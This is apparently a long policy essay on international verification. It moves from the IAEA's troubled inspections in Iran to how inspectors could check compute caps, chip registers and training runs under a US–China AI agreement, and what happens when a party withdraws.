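The charge about a pretext rests mainly on dates. The strikes of June 2025 began a day after the Board's finding, and the war of 2026 began a day after the IAEA's report of 27 February. In a note circulated before the referral, Iran called the timing of the June attack proof of a "hidden agenda", according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. Israel could not have prepared a 12-day campaign overnight, so the vote did not cause it, though a government with its plans ready might well have waited for the vote. The February date is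 weaker evidence, because the IAEA reports before every quarterly Board meeting, so an attack at any time has a fair chance of falling close to a report.

Neither document gave anyone legal authority to use force, and the Board's June resolution supported the talks between the United States and Iran. But governments do use the agency's findings to justify their actions. The Jewish Press editorial argues that the reason for the strikes was Iran's stockpile and its refusal to account for it. The stockpile may have been a reason, but inspectors were still verifying it in June 2025, and Iran's refusal came later.

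The charge about targets is harder to assess. Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. There is no independent confirmation that he did. The sites at Natanz and Fordow were publicly known long before 2025, and satellites had photographed them for years.

But information about Iran's uranium could reach an attacker without any inspector leaking it. The IAEA circulates its reports to member states, including the United States, and Bloomberg had seen the restricted November report by the day it went out. In November 2025 the Board asked the IAEA to send the locations of Iran's uranium to the Security Council, where the United States has a permanent seat. The agency needs to know where the surviving 60% uranium is to verify the stock, and an attacker would need the same information to destroy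 it. President Trump was still threatening new strikes, telling reporters on 4 September 2026 that "we may hit Pickaxe very soon", a reference to a fortified mountain site south of Natanz.

In early November the US State Department made Iran's argument easier to make by offering up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and staff, and on their movements. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, also publicised the offer. The offer's justification cites the IAEA's findings on 60% enrichment and the loss of oversight of centrifuges, according to Fakti's *US offers up to $20 million for information on Iran’s nuclear program*.

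Araghchi wrote to the UN and to Grossi that the US reward offer encouraged espionage and exposed scientists to assassination. He asked Grossi to protect inspection data and to raise the matter with the Board, according to UA.News' *Iran urges UN, IAEA to condemn US $20m reward offer*. Iran also suggested that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. The offer does not mention inspectors, but few other foreigners enter Iranian nuclear plants. Grossi replied on 12 November that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. He could hardly promise more, since he does not control what governments do with the reports they receive.

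The IAEA acknowledged in November that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", as Hürriyet Daily News reported, but Grossi maintains that Iran cannot suspend its legal obligations unilaterally "under any circumstances". Iran has argued that it does not owe full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. The NPT allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. Iran has not withdrawn, and the treaty has no provision for remaining a member while keeping inspectors out.

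The four Western powers defended the agency's work as "professional, independent, and impartial" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). At the Board meeting of 19 November 2026 they accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Najafi answered that blaming Iran meant "reversing cause and effect", according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The American signature weakened the statement in Iranian eyes, because the United States had bombed the sites to which the four governments were demanding that inspectors return.

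The editorial in The Jewish Press also argues that openness is the surest protection against attack, but Israel and the United States struck Iran while inspectors were visiting almost every day. Secrecy did not protect Iran either. It had closed the bombed sites to inspectors for eight months when the second war began. Uncertainty about a stock of near-weapons-grade uranium may make another strike more likely.

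In his November report, Grossi asked Iran to consider "gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, and he has urged both sides to revisit the Cairo agreement. Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances". On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement, but on 12 November Trump suggested that no such agreement was needed.

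## 2023–2026: what an AI agreement would ask inspectors to measure

The IAEA has lost access to Iran's uranium, but it has always known how to measure the material. Since 2023, researchers writing about agreements on advanced AI have first had to work out what an inspector could measure.

Most proposals start with computing power. A developer trains a large AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's "weights", the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The arithmetic operations the chips perform during training can be counted. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at about 10²⁵ for the most powerful models of the time.

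*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares computing power with the other things a developer needs. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have many other uses. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised and are bulky in large numbers, so inspectors could account for them without prying into much else.

### Four rules and what an inspector would check

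| Proposed rule | Quantity to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | Operations spent on each training run | Training records that agree with chip and power data |
| A limit on data-centre size | Number and type of chips at each site | A chip register, inspectors' counts, satellite images |
| A pause on certain training runs | Whether any such run took place | An account of everything the large clusters did |
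| Required safety tests | Which model took the test, and its score | Test results tied to the version in use |

The EU's AI Act already uses training compute to decide which models face extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations. But the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on what developers report, and none has an independent technical way to check it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

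The limit on size is the simplest of the four to verify. As Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors would only have to make sure they knew of every large cluster, not what the chips were doing. A pause is harder because inspectors would have to confirm something did not happen. Iran kept no nuclear material at Fordow, so any uranium there would have been a breach. But during an AI pause, most chips would presumably keep running on permitted work.

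Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses. Inspectors would check that declared activities are what the operator says they are, and look for undeclared ones, both inside known data centres and elsewhere.

### Chip registers and location checks

A register would give each advanced AI chip an identity number and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because so few companies are involved in making the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The register would serve the same purpose as the IAEA's count of centrifuge rotors.

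Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The baseline for an AI chip register would therefore depend partly on what owners declared, as the count of Iran's rotors did.

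Inspectors could check a chip's location in person, by video, or by timing its replies to messages from servers at known places. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls remote video inspection "relatively established" and the timing method "novel". No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that chips will need better security to protect the key.

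### Satellites and power meters

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment is visible. Ten megawatts is roughly the demand of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day in training, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

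Epoch AI used satellite images and public documents to locate data centres that held 15% of the 20.2 million chips. It looked only for large sites, and governments could presumably find more.

Power meters inside a known data centre can show more. Wasil and colleagues suggested converting energy use into an estimate of operations, but thought this would catch only large violations. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gave a first estimate in October. In most large training runs the chips work in step, computing and then exchanging results, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. The paper's software follows that rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations where the operator hid nothing, it detected at least 96% of training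 runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter taking two readings a second.

A 1% rate would still mean about ten false alarms in every 1,000 checks of honest operators, so inspectors would need a way to follow up. The result also needs confirmation in real data centres. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements from real hardware, but from only one chip model, the Nvidia H200.

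### On-site inspection

Wasil and colleagues listed what inspectors would look at in a data centre: chip identity numbers, logs of chip activity, total computing capacity, signs of tampering and records of large training runs. Inspectors could visit on a schedule, visit at short notice to investigate a suspicion, or stay permanently. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

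A chip looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors can count chips by sight but learn little about what they are doing unless they are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that where monitoring leaves doubts, the operator should cut the power and inspectors should verify that the machines stay off. That would resemble the IAEA's monitoring of the stored centrifuges at Natanz, though it would cost the owner far more.

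Inspectors could also talk to staff. Three of the six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These need no new technology. OpenAI's GPT-4 report credits 287 contributors, any of whom might notice a false declaration. But nobody knows how well interviews would work if a government chose the staff for loyalty, and if AI systems did more of the research, there would be fewer people to interview.

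### Recomputing part of a training run

An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it:

1. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code used in each interval.
2. It gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file.
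3. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation on a separate machine and compares the results with the saved copies.

Even without cheating, two runs of the same computation may give slightly different results, because chips round their numbers and can add them in different orders. Baker and colleagues describe how to remove such differences when checking a model's answers to users, for example by using whole-number arithmetic. For training, they expect the inspector to reproduce the results only approximately and to need further tests to detect false records.

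Both sides would also have to trust the separate computers that repeat the work, because weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that inspectors would operate in a building the developer guards, and little more than a verdict on compliance could leave it. The cluster does not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

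*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes fingerprinting and timestamping all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. This would not help with undeclared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) suggests logging training data, which would let inspectors check compliance with, for example, a limit on AI-generated text.

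### Devices on or beside the chips

The closest equivalent to the online enrichment monitor would be a meter that counted a chip's operations as it ran. H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary.

One alternative is to build security circuits into new chips. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Another is to seal the chip in a case with a separate guard processor that monitors its inputs and outputs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also favour separate devices where possible, since replacing four million H100s at $30,000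 each would cost $120 billion.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler way to limit what the hardware can do. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. They could still generate text for users, but could not efficiently join a large training run. This resembles filling the Arak reactor vessel with concrete, because inspectors would check a physical condition and would not need to monitor every use.

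### A month of computing

Suppose an agreement capped each training run at 10²⁵ operations, and an inspector wanted to check a cluster of 10,000 H100s over 30 days. Baker and colleagues give the H100's peak speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and say that training commonly achieves about half of the peak. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so the cluster could perform

10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

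The cluster could reach the cap in about 12 days at the H100's peak speed for arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Many training runs use 16-bit numbers, for which the peak is about half as high, and the cluster would then need 23 days. An agreement would therefore have to define what counts as an operation as well as set the cap.

An electricity meter offers a partial check. Baker and colleagues estimate operations by multiplying the power the chips draw by the operations they perform per unit of energy, and adding this up over time. At 10 megawatts the cluster would use 7,200 megawatt-hours in the month, and its chips would perform about 10¹² operations per joule. The operations-per-joule figure has to come from calibration, like the constant in the enrichment monitor's formula, and it varies with the chip, its temperature and the type of work. If it were 10% off, the total would be too. That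 error hardly matters here, because the cluster clearly could have exceeded the cap and the inspector has to find out what it was doing.

An operator might declare one training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations and say that it used the chips to serve customers for the rest of the month.

| | Chip-hours | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Total available | 7.2 million | 100% |
| Declared training run | 1.4 million | 19% |
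| Declared customer service | 5.8 million | 81% |
| Needed for an undeclared 10²⁵ run, at half of peak speed | 2.8 million | 39% |
| Needed for the same run at full peak speed | 1.4 million | 19% |

To confirm the declaration, the inspector would first check that the chips were there. The IAEA's sampling formula works here unchanged. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 500 of the 10,000 chips were missing, the inspector would have to check only 46, chosen at random.

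Checking the declared training run would also be manageable. If the operator had saved it in 1,000 segments and 100 of them were false, rerunning 23 random segments would give the same 90% chance of finding at least one false segment. A trusted cluster of 100 H100s could do this in about two weeks.

The inspector would spend most of the work checking the 5.8 million chip-hours used to serve customers, which could hide a training run twice the size of the cap. This would require traffic records, a sample of customers' requests to rerun, and power data consistent with both. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the requests for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing them. But the requests may include medical or government secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep them.

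The inspector could leave fewer than 1.4 million chip-hours, or 19% of the month's total, unexplained and still rule out an undeclared run above the cap that month, even at peak speed. But a training run can last for months. Over six months, the same 1.4 million chip-hours would be only about 3% of the total, so an inspector would have to add up the gaps, as the IAEA does with material unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues write that sensors outside the chips will always leave some margin of error. Such sensors would work best under an agreement that could tolerate a small share of unexplained computing.

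### How computing differs from enriched uranium

In this comparison, chips correspond to centrifuges, operations to separative work, and weights to enriched uranium. The IAEA could sample a cylinder of uranium and learn its enrichment level regardless of who made it or when, so inspectors who arrived late could still establish what Iran had produced. A file of weights contains no similar record of the operations used to produce it. If monitoring lapsed for a month, inspectors could recount the chips, but they would depend on the operator's files to learn what the chips had computed. The IAEA had the same problem with the rotors Iran made at Karaj while the cameras were gone.

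Inspectors can also account for uranium because any that leaves one place must be somewhere else, but model weights can be copied without loss. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive. This affects how a breach can be remedied as well as how it can be detected. Iran could correct its heavy-water overruns by shipping the excess abroad, and inspectors could check that it had arrived. A government that had trained a forbidden model could delete it in front of inspectors, but they could not confirm that no other copy existed.

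Computing also leaves no trace like the uranium particles that survived Iran's cleaning of the Kalaye workshop. Its heat disperses, and the only remaining evidence is in logs and people's memories.

Centrifuges and AI chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses, but the uses of AI chips are harder to separate. The 2015 deal could confine enrichment to one plant because Iran had little other use for its centrifuges. The world's 20.2 million leading AI chips are spread across many countries and companies, and some run climate models or financial simulations that inspectors would have to check in other ways.

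The last difference is that physics fixes how far uranium at a given enrichment level is from weapons grade, while training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relation keeps shifting. According to Ansari, the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and some researchers already want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for any given ability, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year.

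Safety tests measure capability more directly, but experts do not agree on which tests to use or what score is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluations is at an early stage. Inspectors could more easily confirm that the tested model was the one in use, by running the test inside a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, a non-profit. The governments would still have to decide what the score meant, much as the Joint Commission decided which uranium counted towards Iran's limit.

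### How near the tools are

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems, although weaker earlier systems had repeatedly missed secret facilities. It concluded that, with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those arms controllers had managed. Scher and Thiergart believe verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with physical access can make up for missing technology.

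They also write that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research first. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most, such as on-chip metering, are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for chip companies to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If companies had begun in 2026, enough of the chips would be in use between 2031 and 2034. He warns that by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

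Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different rules and different amounts of access. Inspectors could probably check a limit on the size of very large data centres now, using counts, cameras, satellites and purchase records. They could not yet check what those data centres computed without seeing secrets that no developer would willingly show them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if governments lowered the size threshold, tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would remain workable, but finding hidden sites would become intractable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives a reason why governments might want to lower it. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a rule on how people use models would require monitoring nearly every relevant cluster.

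Until the hardware is ready, an agreement would have to rely mainly on inspectors inside the data centres and staff willing to talk to them. This could start sooner than verification by hardware, but it might not last as long, since a government can send inspectors home, as Iran showed.

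## 2023–2026: who would verify an agreement among AI powers

If an AI agreement relies on inspectors inside data centres, governments must also decide who employs them. Writers on AI governance often suggest a body like the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos, who sorted proposals for international AI institutions into seven models. The IAEA was one of the most frequent examples of a body that enforces rules. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use on AI.

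*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and an export-control arrangement. It concludes that an agreement needs strong inspection powers. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The paper also describes how Iran hid nuclear sites until 2002, and how the United States left the 2015 deal while inspectors were confirming that Iran complied. Most of its lessons, such as the need for inspections and for a balance between openness and secrecy, help more with a state that hides things than with one that leaves openly.

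Writers disagree about who would belong to such a body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an agency of US allies more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to US chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency of allies might start sooner, but it would not inspect America's main competitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead offers a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run their own verification. Scher and Thiergart also ask how the two governments could check each other, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

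### Talks and pledges in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US administration, mainly because of how Washington had staffed them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

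Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The passages from both governments' statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, but do not mention limits on AI or a way to verify them. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

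After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so inspectors would have no text to check against. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrower steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing.

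In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a voluntary one-page commitment to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Iran could refuse individual inspectors but could not replace the IAEA, whereas a company that hires its auditor can presumably hire a different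 one.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, also committed the company in September to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). As of early December 2026, none of these steps has created an international inspectorate. The evaluators and auditors would check American companies, and a Chinese government that distrusted Washington would have little reason to rely on them.

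### Whom the inspectors check, and under which treaty

Under the 2015 deal, inspectors checked only Iran's nuclear programme, but under an agreement among AI powers they would inspect every party. This could make the agreement more stable, because a government that expelled the inspectors would risk losing information about its rival's data centres. Iran had no such information to lose, and it responded to American sanctions by restricting the IAEA's access.

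The IAEA's record, however, provides little evidence that powerful states would accept this. As Baker notes, the nonproliferation treaties bind all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons, so that record comes almost entirely from states that have agreed not to acquire them. In return, the NPT promises those states access to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain might attract countries without advanced AI, but the United States and China would gain little because their companies already build their own models.

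When Iran ended the nuclear deal's extra measures in 2021, inspectors kept access to its declared plants under an older safeguards agreement. Governments could similarly put a chip register and the right to count chips into a permanent treaty, and the cap on training into a separate deal, so that counting could continue if the cap failed. The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* recommends the same foundation for Iran, calling a return to the safeguards agreement "non-negotiable".

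A permanent AI treaty would take time, though. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that IAEA members agreed on the model for today's safeguards agreements thirteen years after founding the agency. Baker proposes starting with a limited system and expanding it, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Iran's conduct after June 2025 raises a more serious objection. Its safeguards agreement is still in force, but Iran blocks most of the inspections.

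### When a party leaves

No report from the inspectors could have kept the United States in the Iran deal in 2018. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) therefore proposes writing the rules for leaving into an AI agreement. A member could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period.

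A cap between the United States and China would pose a different problem, because a government that left the agreement would already have the data centres. Finke also concedes that unless members can switch off one another's computing, they have little reason beyond their reputation to comply. Some researchers propose giving each government a key that could switch off the other's AI infrastructure. But governments that want this because they distrust each other may refuse to hand over a key for the same reason.

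The Iran deal's voting rules caused a less noticed problem. After the United States left, the Europeans were, on a plain reading of the text, one vote short of the number needed to order access to a suspect site on their own. Future negotiators could require a majority of the remaining members, a rule that would have given the Europeans enough votes.

But majority voting doesn't always work. Suppose that nine governments belong to an AI commission, the United States with four allies and China with three partners, and that five votes can order an inspection. If the United States leaves, a majority of the remaining eight is still five, and its allies have only four. In a commission of two, either member can block every decision. The US–Russian commission for New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, decided by consensus, and by January 2023 Russia had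 not agreed to a session since October 2021. Inspectors could instead choose their own sites without a vote, as they do under the Additional Protocol. That would help each government check the others but make it harder to protect its own secrets.

The 2015 deal's expiry dates gave Trump a reason to leave it, and because of them the Europeans had to either use snapback in 2025 or lose it. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which members would set up a new organisation to work out when it would be safe to relax the cap. They would then raise the cap in steps.

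Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the fixed period preparing for a burst of training at the end. Conditions based on expert judgement might avoid this, but they are hard to define. Finke considers a council that would estimate the chance of human extinction over a period such as 25 years, with and without the agreement. A government that disagreed with the estimate would feel that the council had overruled it on a matter of national security. A permanent cap doesn't solve this either, since members would have to revise it regularly as algorithms improved, and each revision would give them another chance to leave.

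### Data, secrets and money

From February 2021, Iran kept the IAEA's recordings and could decide whether inspectors ever saw them. An AI agreement could specify who holds the data before any dispute arises. The operator would send encrypted copies of its logs to a third country, and one official from each side would hold half of the key. The agreement would list the events that require the officials to open the files.

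However, the logs of a company's largest cluster could reveal how it trains its models, and few governments would trust that the other side's spies could not steal or break the encryption key. Companies could instead deposit only digital fingerprints of the logs, but a government could still refuse to produce the logs. Neither method would cover the period after a government switched off the recording.

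A more dangerous secrecy problem is that inspectors' information could help an attacker, as Iran has argued. Baker is fairly optimistic that states can manage such fears. Nearly all states tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Satellites can already find most large data centres, so a list of their locations would reveal little.

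The two nuclear powers could disclose their bases partly because each expected enough of its weapons to survive an attack to strike back. A data centre has no such protection, and inspectors who walked through one would see the power supply, cooling and network connections that a saboteur would want to know about. Companies also have secrets to protect. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information.

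Money is probably the easiest of these problems. The IAEA at first relied on donations for its extra work in Iran, which cost an estimated €9.2 million a year, about the price of 350 H100 chips at $30,000 each. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. Compulsory dues could therefore easily fund an AI inspectorate, and members would not have to renew their support every year.

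Staff would be harder to find. In 2023 Iran legally excluded some of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. An AI inspectorate could guard against this by training more specialists than it needed, from many countries. But most people who understand very large training runs work for the companies they would have to inspect, or for a competitor. A former employee would know where to look but might hope to return to the company.

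### Three ways to organise the inspectors

The IAEA is the model for an *international inspectorate*, whose staff answer to a director and a board of member states. Its great advantage in Iran was that it could keep working after a party left the deal. Inspectors kept the deal's full access for almost three years after the American withdrawal. FDD, a persistent critic of the deal, wrote in June 2026 that only the IAEA could provide an independent baseline of Iran's nuclear capacity (FDD (2026)).

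The main weakness of the IAEA as a model for AI is enforcement. Ansari points out that an "IAEA for AI" would, like the IAEA, depend on the consent of states and have no power to enforce its findings. The United States and China could each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. An inspectorate could still warn the other members in time for them to respond on their own. A right to inspect may also go unused, as the 24-day procedure did in Iran. According to Baker and colleagues, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but none has taken place.

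With *reciprocal inspection*, the powers check each other without an outside body. Under START I, which entered into force in 1994, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's sites, sometimes at short notice. They also monitored certain facilities around the clock, checking every vehicle large enough to carry a missile or other item covered by the treaty. New START replaced this permanent presence in 2011 with periodic inspections and data exchanges. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* borrows another feature of these treaties, a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation.

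As with the Iran deal, a dispute over something the treaty did not cover ended New START's inspections. The United States and Russia paused them during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and missiles, but neither could send inspectors to confirm it. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. In November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit, which Russia's president also attended, had included a "very robust discussion" of containing the growth of nuclear weapons (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)).

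Argentina and Brazil offer a mixed model, combining mutual and international inspection. Both had worked on sensitive nuclear technology outside international inspection. In the late 1980s their presidents visited a Brazilian enrichment plant and an Argentine plant for separating plutonium. In 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, in which inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. The IAEA inspects alongside it under a four-party agreement. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (2015) emphasises that the two governments began this without outside pressure, and that special inspection rules let them avoid fully disclosing their enrichment facilities.

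AI powers might like a system such as Argentina and Brazil's, in which a rival's experts do the closest checking and an outside agency vouches for the result to everyone else. But those inspections helped confirm a decision the two countries had already made to end their rivalry, and the United States and China have made no such decision. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead over Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

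In June 2026 Vice President Vance said that a memorandum between Washington and Tehran provided for both American and IAEA involvement in diluting Iran's high enriched uranium and removing it from Iranian control, according to Al Majalla's *Trump's 2026 Iran deal differs from Obama's 2015 JCPOA*. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, warned that imprecise wording concealed disagreements and could doom the deal like earlier ones. By the end of July, JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) called the framework "now-defunct".

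### A compute cap that one side leaves

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap each training run at 10²⁶ operations for ten years, and either can withdraw with four months' notice. Washington gives notice on 1 March of the third year, and on 1 July it is free to train larger models. The largest US cluster has the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, and China's largest has that of 40,000.

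At the speed assumed earlier, the American cluster performs about 10²⁰ operations a second. It reaches the old cap in 12 days and could finish a run ten times larger in 117 days, around 26 October. The Chinese cluster would need about 292 days for the same run. If it also started on 1 July, it would finish in the following April, and every week that Beijing waited would add a week to the gap. (If the developers used 16-bit numbers, all these times would roughly double.)

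Beijing therefore has to decide quickly whether to leave too, and the choice of inspectors affects what it knows when it decides:

| Arrangement | March to June | United States from July | China from July |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | Inspectors work in both countries | They leave, unless a permanent treaty lets them count chips | They stay for as long as China allows |
| Reciprocal inspection | Each side inspects the other, if it still issues visas | Chinese inspectors leave | American inspectors leave |
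| Mixed model | The joint and outside agencies both work | The joint agency stops; the outside one stays if it has a separate treaty | The same |

With an *international inspectorate*, China would be roughly where Iran was in May 2018, with inspectors confirming its compliance with a deal that the United States had left. Iran waited almost 14 months before exceeding a limit on uranium, but China would have much less reason to wait, since the United States could finish a model far above the cap within four months. If a permanent treaty still let inspectors count American chips, they could at least tell Beijing whether a cluster had 100,000 chips or a million, which might prevent a panicked response. They could no longer say what the chips were computing.

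*Reciprocal inspection* would leave Beijing with what Wasil and colleagues, in their paper on verification methods, call "national technical means". These methods, such as satellites, informants, customs records and financial intelligence, need no permission from the other side. They could reveal a new data centre or an unusual purchase of chips, but probably not the size of a particular training run. If both governments promised to observe the cap anyway, as Washington and Moscow did with their warheads in 2023, neither could check that the other was complying. A limit on the size of data centres would be more durable, because both could still check compliance by satellite.

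Under the *mixed model*, the joint agency would stop working if one of its two members left. The outside agency could continue in both countries only if a separate treaty gave it the right to be there. Argentina and Brazil created their joint agency in one agreement and brought in the IAEA through another, but the joint agency is also a party to the second. Neither country has left, so nobody has tested whether the IAEA's inspections would continue without the joint agency. A government that had just abandoned the cap might also ignore the separate treaty, as Iran has done with its safeguards agreement since the bombing.

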